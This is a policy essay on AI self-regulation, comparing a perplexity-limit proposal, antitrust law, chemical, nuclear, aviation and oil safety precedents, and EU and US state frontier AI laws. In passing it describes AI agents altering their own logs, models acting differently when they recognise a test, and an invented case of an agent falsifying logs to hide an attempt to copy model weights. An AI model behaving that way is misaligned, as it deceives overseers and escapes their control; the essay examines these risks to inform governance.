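On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) made a more specific proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where a lower score is better. They would all agree not to go below a set score until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

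The proposal addresses the fear of losing to a rival, because everyone would stop at the same point. It also ties the stop to monitoring, which Pachocki had reason to emphasise because he had reported in September that OpenAI could rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring as its models improved.

But he named no first limit or starting date, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. There may be little time to settle either. On OpenAI's scale, which uses the logarithm of perplexity, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) puts the recent decline at about 0.16 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.7 within about eight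 months.

Critics mostly welcomed the idea and doubted the measure. Their objections matter here because a breach that nobody can establish is a breach that nobody can punish:

- Scores from different companies aren't comparable. Models read text in small pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic cuts each word into more of them. A simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are.
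- Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, because OpenAI tested its models on its own private code.
- A company can make its score worse without making its model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably predict ordinary text badly.
- Perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, puts it, this misses "at least half the picture".

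Anthropic's Jared Kaplan supported the last objection by comparing two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining score, but o3 was more capable overall, scoring 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's own scale. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also fears that companies would respond to such a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. He thinks this stage carries a greater risk of misalignment, and says flawed training environments contributed to some of the recent incidents. If he is right, a limit on pretraining alone could make rogue AI more likely.

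Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Those measure the danger more directly but depend more on judgement. Larsen and colleagues consider a single number harder to game than a company's written argument that its model is safe. They conclude that a perplexity limit would be good but worse than other ways of slowing down.

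One encouraging sign was an exchange of disclosures between OpenAI and Anthropic. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve, "responding in kind". Rivals can evidently reciprocate openness that puts a company at a disadvantage, although giving up some secrecy is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

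The race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that disclosures need to be paired with a limit, because disclosures alone only tell companies how close the race is. Even an effective limit would let the companies behind catch up while the leader waited, and a leader with a small lead takes the most risks once the race resumes. Pachocki's plan for a series of limits would help, but only if the companies agreed on each new limit before lifting the old one.

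Nobody has yet said what would happen to a company that exceeded the proposed limit. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose a movable limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to 凤凰网, they argued that shared standards would protect cautious companies from losing out, but did not explain who would enforce those standards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for legislation a few hours earlier. Fauchet (2026) objects in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them", and adds that the same is true of countries.

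### Antitrust law

American antitrust law might prevent companies from adopting a limit and a penalty even if they agreed on both. It prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by the leading companies to hold back their best products could look like one.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that by mid-September Amodei and Altman had both said publicly that AI development needed to slow down. Those statements alone would probably not break the law. Executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed to act on it, and American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a policy, as the signatories of the July letter did. But a signed common limit would be an agreement between competitors, and anyone challenging it could cite the text, so a more binding commitment would carry more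 legal risk.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to unsafe structures. The US Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous, and left such arguments to Congress. An AI company that defended an agreed slowdown by saying that racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

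OpenAI has promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". The legal risk depends on what the labs agree to do. Competitors in many industries write technical standards together, and a common way of testing models or reporting incidents would probably be legal if it didn't restrict what anyone could sell. A joint decision to stop training when a model reaches a certain test score is much riskier. Han and colleagues found that punishment by the other companies could make pledges work, but this is also much riskier because competitors would be acting together to slow down a rival.

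The government could grant the companies a waiver from antitrust law, but they could then use talks about when to release their models to divide up customers or keep prices high. The leading companies could also set a limit that suited their own products and held back challengers. A smaller step would be guidance from regulators on what the law allows, which would make it easier for companies to share test results and warnings. Guidance could not protect a binding limit from a private lawsuit, though, because courts don't have to follow it. If the government set the limit itself, each company would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its rivals, and a public authority could punish violations.

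## How has self-regulation worked in other hazardous industries?

Self-regulation has reduced danger in some hazardous industries, but its best-known success, in nuclear power, had a regulator behind it that could shut companies down. American chemical companies tried a version without penalties, and those that joined cut their toxic emissions no faster than those that stayed out. Nuclear operators, who inspected one another, probably did much better. Aviation had strict laws, but the regulator let an aircraft manufacturer do much of the checking itself, and 346 people died in two crashes of the same model.

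### Chemicals: a programme without penalties

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that all its members had to adopt.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was much like an AI company's safety framework. It specified what companies had to manage but let each company set its own targets. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment. One board member of the industry association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently broke the rules, but it had never done so when King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

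King and Lenox used the toxic release reports that US law requires factories to file. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's total with what they would expect from a facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry that year.

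Companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, already polluted more than comparable companies. In King and Lenox's simpler statistical models, members also improved more slowly after 1990, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies. The evidence that membership failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

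Companies outside the programme accounted for most of the faster improvement in toxicity-weighted emissions after 1990. Their annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. A trade association could still have truthfully claimed great progress, because the industry as a whole cut these emissions by nearly half over the period.

Later research on pollution found even worse results. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants. King and Lenox suggest this may happen because membership makes bad companies harder to tell from good ones, which shields them from outside pressure.

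The results for accidents are better, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership cut serious accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the same work, reports that member plants had more accidents than the others, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The benefit appears only after the researchers adjust for the kind of company that joins, and it is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

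Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think members reduced accidents because doing so was cheap and saved them money. A chief executive who focuses on safety can prevent many accidents, and the company pays less for insurance and liability. Reducing pollution, however, takes expensive equipment, and the company gains little if the law doesn't restrict the chemical.

If the same is true of AI, self-regulation should work best for cheap precautions that protect the company itself, such as monitoring agents that could damage its own servers, and worst for expensive precautions that mainly protect other people, such as holding back a profitable model. The AI companies' record on their promises fits this pattern fairly well, apart from OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

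### Adding outside auditors did not help much

The chemical industry eventually accepted outside checks. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to King and Lenox's findings by citing a modernised management system and a new security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member of Responsible Care had to be certified by a third party.

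Third-party certification of voluntary programs seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a small benefit.

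The likely explanation is that certifiers checked whether a company had a proper management system, and a company can have one and still pollute. This precedent raises doubts about the external auditors that the September 2026 accord calls for.

Responsible Care may nevertheless have given its members the reputational protection they wanted. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, but less once the programme existed. Together with the emissions results, this suggests that the programme did more to protect the industry's reputation than to reduce its emissions.

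All these studies relied on data that the law required companies to report. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of them, because nobody outside the developers has counts of unauthorised actions to compare across companies. If AI self-regulation were failing as Responsible Care did, it might take years to find out.

### Nuclear power: inspectors, insurers and a regulator

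In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Utilities across the country realised that one operator's mistake could turn the public against all of them. Their new safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), began work the same year. Its founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King).

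INPO sends experienced inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, into every American nuclear plant. They watch people work and rate the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public. It tells the plant's chief executive what it found and shows the ratings to the chief executives of the other utilities, most of whom don't want to rank last among their peers.

A bad INPO rating can cost a utility money because the utilities' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires INPO membership, and federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance, so a utility that INPO expelled could struggle to stay in business. Utilities also have a direct stake in each other's safety. Under federal law, if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors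 have to contribute.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO and can fine or close a plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", according to King and Lenox. INPO seldom calls on the NRC directly, and by the time of King and Lenox's study it had given the NRC INPO's assessment of a plant only twice.

The main evidence that this arrangement worked is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over one hundred interviews. Rees describes an appalling state of safety before Three Mile Island and a dramatic improvement afterwards, and he treats INPO as a powerful cause. He is persuasive about how INPO influenced managers, but he had no comparison group because every US nuclear utility joined INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused.

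INPO and the NRC both inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while leaking acid was eating a large hole in the steel lid of its reactor, but neither caught the damage. Workers discovered it in 2002, when only a thin lining was left to hold back the pressure.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's dealings with Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, show in unusual detail how the parts worked together. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a confidential letter to a board committee at the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. The company's president then sent the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

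In December 1984, INPO found clear evidence of decline at the plant and told the company's top executives. A year later it gave the plant its lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, but found the company's managers defensive. The regulator, the NRC, wasn't having much more success. In June 1986, it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the shutdown of both reactors after its investigators validated information that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). Witnesses later told the company about video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

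INPO had correctly identified a badly managed plant more than two years before the shutdown, but it couldn't make the company change. Its inspectors apparently didn't know that operators were sleeping on duty, presumably because the operators stayed awake when inspectors were present.

The company kept resisting after the shutdown. Its executives blamed the operators, while INPO told the board committee that the real problem was at headquarters and that improvements were unlikely to last. In September 1987, the NRC's chairman gave the executives what a spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). That December, the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation, and relented only when Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

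Pate wrote his letter in January 1988. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to TMIA (2019), a campaign group that monitors nuclear plants in the area. INPO had been making similar criticisms for three years, but they carried much more weight once Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart two reactors that were earning nothing.

### The 737 MAX: strict law, delegated checking

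Self-regulation in aviation operates within binding regulation. An airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. But the FAA has far fewer engineers than the manufacturers, so it authorises some of their employees to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed its employees while they did this work for the FAA.

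The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' input. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018, false readings caused it to push a Lion Air flight's nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, much the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

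The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had made its MCAS software considerably more powerful during development, and that key FAA officials did not know. The FAA had also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

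The FAA also made a serious mistake. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash, when China and Europe had already done so.

Under much the same system of delegation, no passenger died in an accident on a large US airline from early 2009 to April 2018. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft best, and a regulator that ignored them would probably miss more problems. But those employees needed protection from their managers, and the FAA needed enough expertise to notice when Boeing had told it too little.

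An AI developer's safety staff are in a similar position. They may know that a model is getting worse at staying within its limits while their colleagues are waiting to release it. A law that relied on their judgement without protecting them could repeat Boeing's problem.

### BP and the lessons of small failures

Defenders of industry monitoring expect companies to learn from small failures before large ones happen. The oil company BP had several good chances to do so. In the summer of 2000, its complex at Grangemouth in Scotland had three potentially life-threatening accidents in two weeks. British inspectors explained what had gone wrong, and BP's chief executive told staff the company would learn from it. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and an independent panel found that BP had missed the chance to make company-wide changes after Grangemouth. In 2010,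 11 people died when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded above a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico.

The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster notes in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) that BP had reported a fall of about 75% in injuries and spills since 1999. But BP had concentrated on common accidents, such as slips and sprains, and neglected the maintenance and design problems that can destroy a refinery. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating the number of harmful requests its chatbot refuses, which are frequent and easy to count, as evidence that its agents are under control.

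BP's record shows that a company can investigate a near miss, promise to change and still fail to do so when budgets are tight. Companies can learn, though, since others had replaced the type of equipment that caused the Texas City explosion long before the explosion. The commission concluded that the offshore industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, but that such oversight would not be enough by itself. It asked whether oil companies could create a body like INPO "as a supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

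### When companies follow through

Case studies can mislead because people tend to study the great successes and the disasters. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used a broader sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to examine which ones followed through after committing to police themselves.

Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

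The finding about threats complicates the usual advice to back self-regulation with the threat of government action. A company that makes a promise to escape a particular punishment may lose interest once the danger has passed, whereas regular inspections give it a reason to continue. The September accord came soon after a series of embarrassing incidents, when several companies badly needed to reassure the public. This suggests the accord may not last, although the finding comes from air pollution and may not apply to AI.

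Self-regulation works best on companies that already behave fairly well. This may matter even more, because a single careless developer could release a rogue AI.

### Does AI meet the conditions for success?

These cases point to four conditions. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives a partly similar list that includes outside coercion, impartial evaluation and a forum for revising the rules. Barnett and King point out that antitrust law often prevents an industry body from punishing its members, which makes the power to exclude particularly hard to obtain.

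| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Boeing 737 MAX | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong after Bhopal | Strong, and partly written into law | Weak | Partial |
| Inspectors with access | None required | Yes | Mostly Boeing's own staff | By invitation |
| Power to exclude | Unused by 2000 | Yes, backed by insurance | The FAA could ground the aircraft | None in the accord |
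| Public authority in reserve | Weak for unregulated chemicals | Strong | Strong on paper, slow in practice | New and mostly untested |

An incident at one AI company affects the others to some extent. The July intrusion led to questions about the whole industry, and six companies signed the accord, including some that had reported no incident. Customers and investors may not distinguish much between developers. Barnett and King cite research on car recalls in which General Motors lost more value after a Ford or Chrysler recall than the company that made the faulty cars did.

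Nuclear utilities mostly had their own territories and didn't compete for customers, so they had little to gain when one of them got into trouble. An AI developer, by contrast, can take customers from a rival that has paused its models after an incident. Some developers are also outside any American agreement. If a foreign company's open-weight model went rogue, every developer might suffer, but the American companies would have no way to discipline the company responsible.

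Competition also makes it harder to copy INPO's inspections. Utilities can lend engineers to inspect each other's plants because there are few secrets to steal. If Google's engineers inspected Anthropic's training runs, they might learn a lot about how to build a better model. AI would probably need inspectors who don't work for any developer. They would lack the job experience that utility engineers bring to inspections, and would have to learn about the work from outside the companies.

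Inspectors would also need more continuous access to AI companies. When INPO was most worried about Peach Bottom, it evaluated the plant about once a year, which was more often than normal. A reactor changes little in a year, but an AI company may replace its model before inspectors finish their report. Annual inspections could still be useful if they examined things that change more slowly, such as who receives an alert and who has the authority to stop a run. OpenAI's main failures in May and June were in arrangements like these.

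Unlike reactors, people behave better when an inspector is present, as the operators at Peach Bottom probably did, and AI models may do the same when they recognise a test. Nuclear inspectors can compensate by examining equipment and records that a sleepy operator can't easily change. Inspectors of AI companies could similarly examine logs of ordinary use and test the company's monitors without warning. However, an AI agent may be able to alter its own logs, as some of OpenAI's agents did in small ways, so inspectors would need records that the agents can't reach.

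The accord has almost no power to exclude. A company that left would lose some goodwill, but it could still buy chips, rent data centres and sell its models. INPO's threat of expulsion works because utilities need insurance and their insurer requires INPO membership. Cloud companies or insurers could in principle require AI developers to join the accord. But the largest developers would be the hardest to exclude, because several frontier developers own their data centres and no insurer could cover the worst harm that a rogue AI might do.

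Company executives have proposed several versions of government-backed self-regulation for AI, and states have passed laws, but nobody has yet shut down a frontier developer's training runs as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. Closing a reactor also stops the danger fairly reliably, whereas an order to shut down a model would do little about copies that had already escaped or that other people had downloaded.

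Even if AI companies and governments created all four conditions, they might not have enough time to make them work. INPO had existed for more than seven years, backed by a powerful regulator, when the NRC found operators asleep on duty at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. AI can change a lot in that time. Seven years before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page.

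## What do binding AI laws require that voluntary pledges do not?

Binding AI laws require frontier developers to report serious incidents to a public authority, to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and to be truthful about both. Companies that don't comply can be fined. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, regardless of what they have pledged. California, New York and Illinois mostly let developers decide whether to reduce those risks, and their fines are very small compared with the developers' revenue.

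The EU's AI Act regulates many kinds of AI but has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those capable enough to do harm on a large scale. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies only to frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of its wording. Illinois legislators voted for SB 315 by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

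The table's state columns follow the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU fines and enforcement date come from the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
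|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report incidents | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
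| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk |
| Internal deployment | Unclear for a model the developer never releases | Yes, through the framework and confidential summaries | Yes, as in California | Yes, as in California |
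| Who verifies | The EU AI Office, which can demand documents and access to models | No routine check. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services reviews incident reports | An independent auditor. The state emergency agency and attorney general review incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
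| Takes effect | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

### Large developers and everyone else

Few models are large enough for the state laws to apply. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above 10²⁶ operations at a handful so far, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test, so it covers more developers.

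The $500 million revenue test exempts small companies that can't afford a compliance department. It could also exempt a well-funded start-up that trains a very capable model but sells almost nothing, for example because it keeps the model for internal research. New York's Act originally defined a large developer by computing power, which would probably have covered such a start-up. The state later switched to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

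A smaller frontier developer still has to report incidents, publish basic facts about each model it releases, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each state applies only to large developers, so the attorney general could not seek a fine under it if a smaller developer broke the law by failing to report an incident.

### Disclosing, keeping a promise and meeting a standard

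A law can require a developer to disclose what it does, to follow its own published policy, or to meet a standard that somebody else sets. For example, xAI released a model that exceeded the limit on dishonesty in its own policy. A duty to disclose would only require xAI to publish the model's score. A duty to follow its policy would make the release illegal, but xAI could raise the limit before its next release. Under an outside standard, somebody other than xAI would set the limit.

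When a large developer releases a model, all three states require it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

The states also require a large developer to "comply with" its own framework, so a developer that ignores its framework now breaks the law. This is the biggest difference from the voluntary pledges. The developer can still change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without violating any of these laws.

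The state laws set hardly any standard for how safe a model must be. California's law lists ten subjects that a company's framework must cover, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and models that evade oversight, but it only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" them. New York's law requires the description to be "in detail". A company that honestly described a weak approach would seem to comply. The laws do set standards for honesty, deadlines and, in California and Illinois, the treatment of whistleblowers.

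Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the act, SB 53, with ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague alignment. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. They argue that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. This is a reasonable way to begin, but it works only if the state gets good evidence. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

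The EU's AI Act holds developers to a standard they don't set themselves. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, test their models against attack and protect them adequately from theft. "Adequately" is vague, but the AI Office can reject a company's interpretation and order changes.

The Code of Practice sets out in more detail what developers should do under the Act. Signatories must write and follow a framework covering loss of control, send the AI Office a report on each model, and normally bring in independent evaluators. Signing is optional, and in 2025 Meta refused while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act in another way. Signatories set many of their own risk thresholds, so the EU, like the states, relies a good deal on developers' judgement, but it can reject that judgement, while the states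 mostly have to accept it.

### What counts as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It can be any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The laws define such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
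- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Loss of control therefore appears by name in the law, unlike in the Seoul commitments. But an AI that escaped and broke into another company's servers would often not count, because nobody would be hurt and the damage would be far below $1 billion. The developer would then have to report the incident only if the AI had also deceived the developer in the way the last item describes. An earlier version of California's bill was broader, but amendments listed in the California State Assembly's analysis limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

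The EU's Code covers more. It gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. A cybersecurity breach includes a model copying its own weights elsewhere, even if nobody is hurt.

The states' reporting periods also start at different points. California gives a company 15 days from "discovering" an incident, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. California's wording gives more leeway to a company that is slow to understand its own alerts, which was OpenAI's main problem in June and July.

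Even a 72-hour reporting deadline would be too slow to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which ended two days after the company detected it. Quick reports are more useful for warning others, since several developers can share a weakness, as Anthropic and Meta did when they used the same contractor. However, the states keep the reports confidential. Officials can share them with other government bodies, but the public gets only an anonymised annual summary. California's first summary is due in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029.

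Employees are another source of information. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation. In California, those staff can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to Wilson Sonsini's comparison of the state laws. California's protection doesn't cover contractors, because the legislature removed them from the bill. This is a serious gap when contractors help run some of the riskiest tests.

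### Models that stay inside the company

The White House commitments of 2023 covered only public releases. The state laws also require a large developer's framework to address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another "reasonable" schedule, while New York's office has to agree to any change.

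The developer writes these summaries, which are confidential. The law doesn't require a full public report until the developer deploys the model, and lending it to an outside tester doesn't count as deployment. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for a year while the public knew nothing about it and the state knew only what was in the summaries.

The EU's position is less clear. Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On that reading, a developer has no duty to test an unreleased research model or report what it does.

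However, the Act requires developers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a company builds from one large pretraining run as the same model. The Act might therefore cover a research version of a product already on sale, but probably not an entirely new model that the company never releases.

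### Who checks

California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework, according to the law firm Akerman. They would probably depend on whistleblowers, journalists, and what the developer publishes about itself. New York's new office can at least write further rules, such as requiring more information after an incident.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois will be the first state to require an independent audit. From 2028, a large developer will have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the requirements on frameworks and disclosure. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to work on the premises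 and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

This is much stronger than the September 2026 accord, under which the auditor's findings go to the company's board. But an Illinois auditor checks whether a company has kept its promises, and a company that promised little could easily pass. Certifiers for the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar limitation.

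### From a framework to a fine

The following example is invented. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue operates in New York in 2027.

1. In January, it registers with the state, pays its share of the new office's costs and publishes a framework. The framework promises that staff will pause any internal agent within 30 minutes of a severe alert they can't explain.
2. Every three months, it sends the office a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.
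3. At 9 a.m. on 1 March, a monitor reports that an agent doing ordinary work has falsified its logs to hide an attempt to copy the model's weights. Staff let the agent run until the next morning.
4. At 9 a.m. on 2 March, engineers confirm the deception and conclude that the agent could have caused a catastrophe. The company now has until 9 a.m. on 5 March to tell New York. California would give it until 17 March.
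5. The company reports on 12 March, a week late. Its report has to contain only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short, plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model.
6. The office reviews the report and passes it to the attorney general, who sues over the late report and the broken 30-minute promise. If the court counts these as a first violation and a later one, the most it can impose is $4 million, or 0.02% of the company's annual revenue.

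This outcome depends on two of the company's own decisions. In step 4, its engineers judged that the deception showed a higher risk of catastrophe. If they had honestly concluded otherwise, the company would have had nothing to report. And if its framework had promised to pause agents "where appropriate", the attorney general would have struggled to prove that the company broke that promise.

Under the EU's AI Act, if the model counted as being on the market, the AI Office could demand documents, test the model itself, order the company to reduce the risk, and seek a fine of up to $600 million. If the company's framework was inadequate, the AI Office could do this even if the company had followed it perfectly.

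### What a breach costs a developer

The table compares the maximum fines with three levels of annual revenue. The lowest is the threshold for the main state duties, the middle one is the invented developer's revenue, and the highest is roughly the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

| Annual revenue | First violation in any of the three states | Later violation in New York or Illinois | Maximum EU fine |
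|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2%, or about 18 hours of revenue | 0.6%, or about 2 days | €15 million |
| $20 billion | 0.005%, or about 26 minutes | 0.015%, or about 79 minutes | $600 million |
| $350 billion | 0.0003%, or about 90 seconds | 0.0009%, or about 4 and a half minutes | $10.5 billion |

The state fines are too small to deter a large developer by themselves. If a developer could gain $10 million by skipping a promised precaution and had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to make skipping it unprofitable. The EU could fine either of the bigger companies in the table that much. A state could do so only by proving dozens of separate violations, and none of the three laws has a rule for counting a breach that lasts for weeks.

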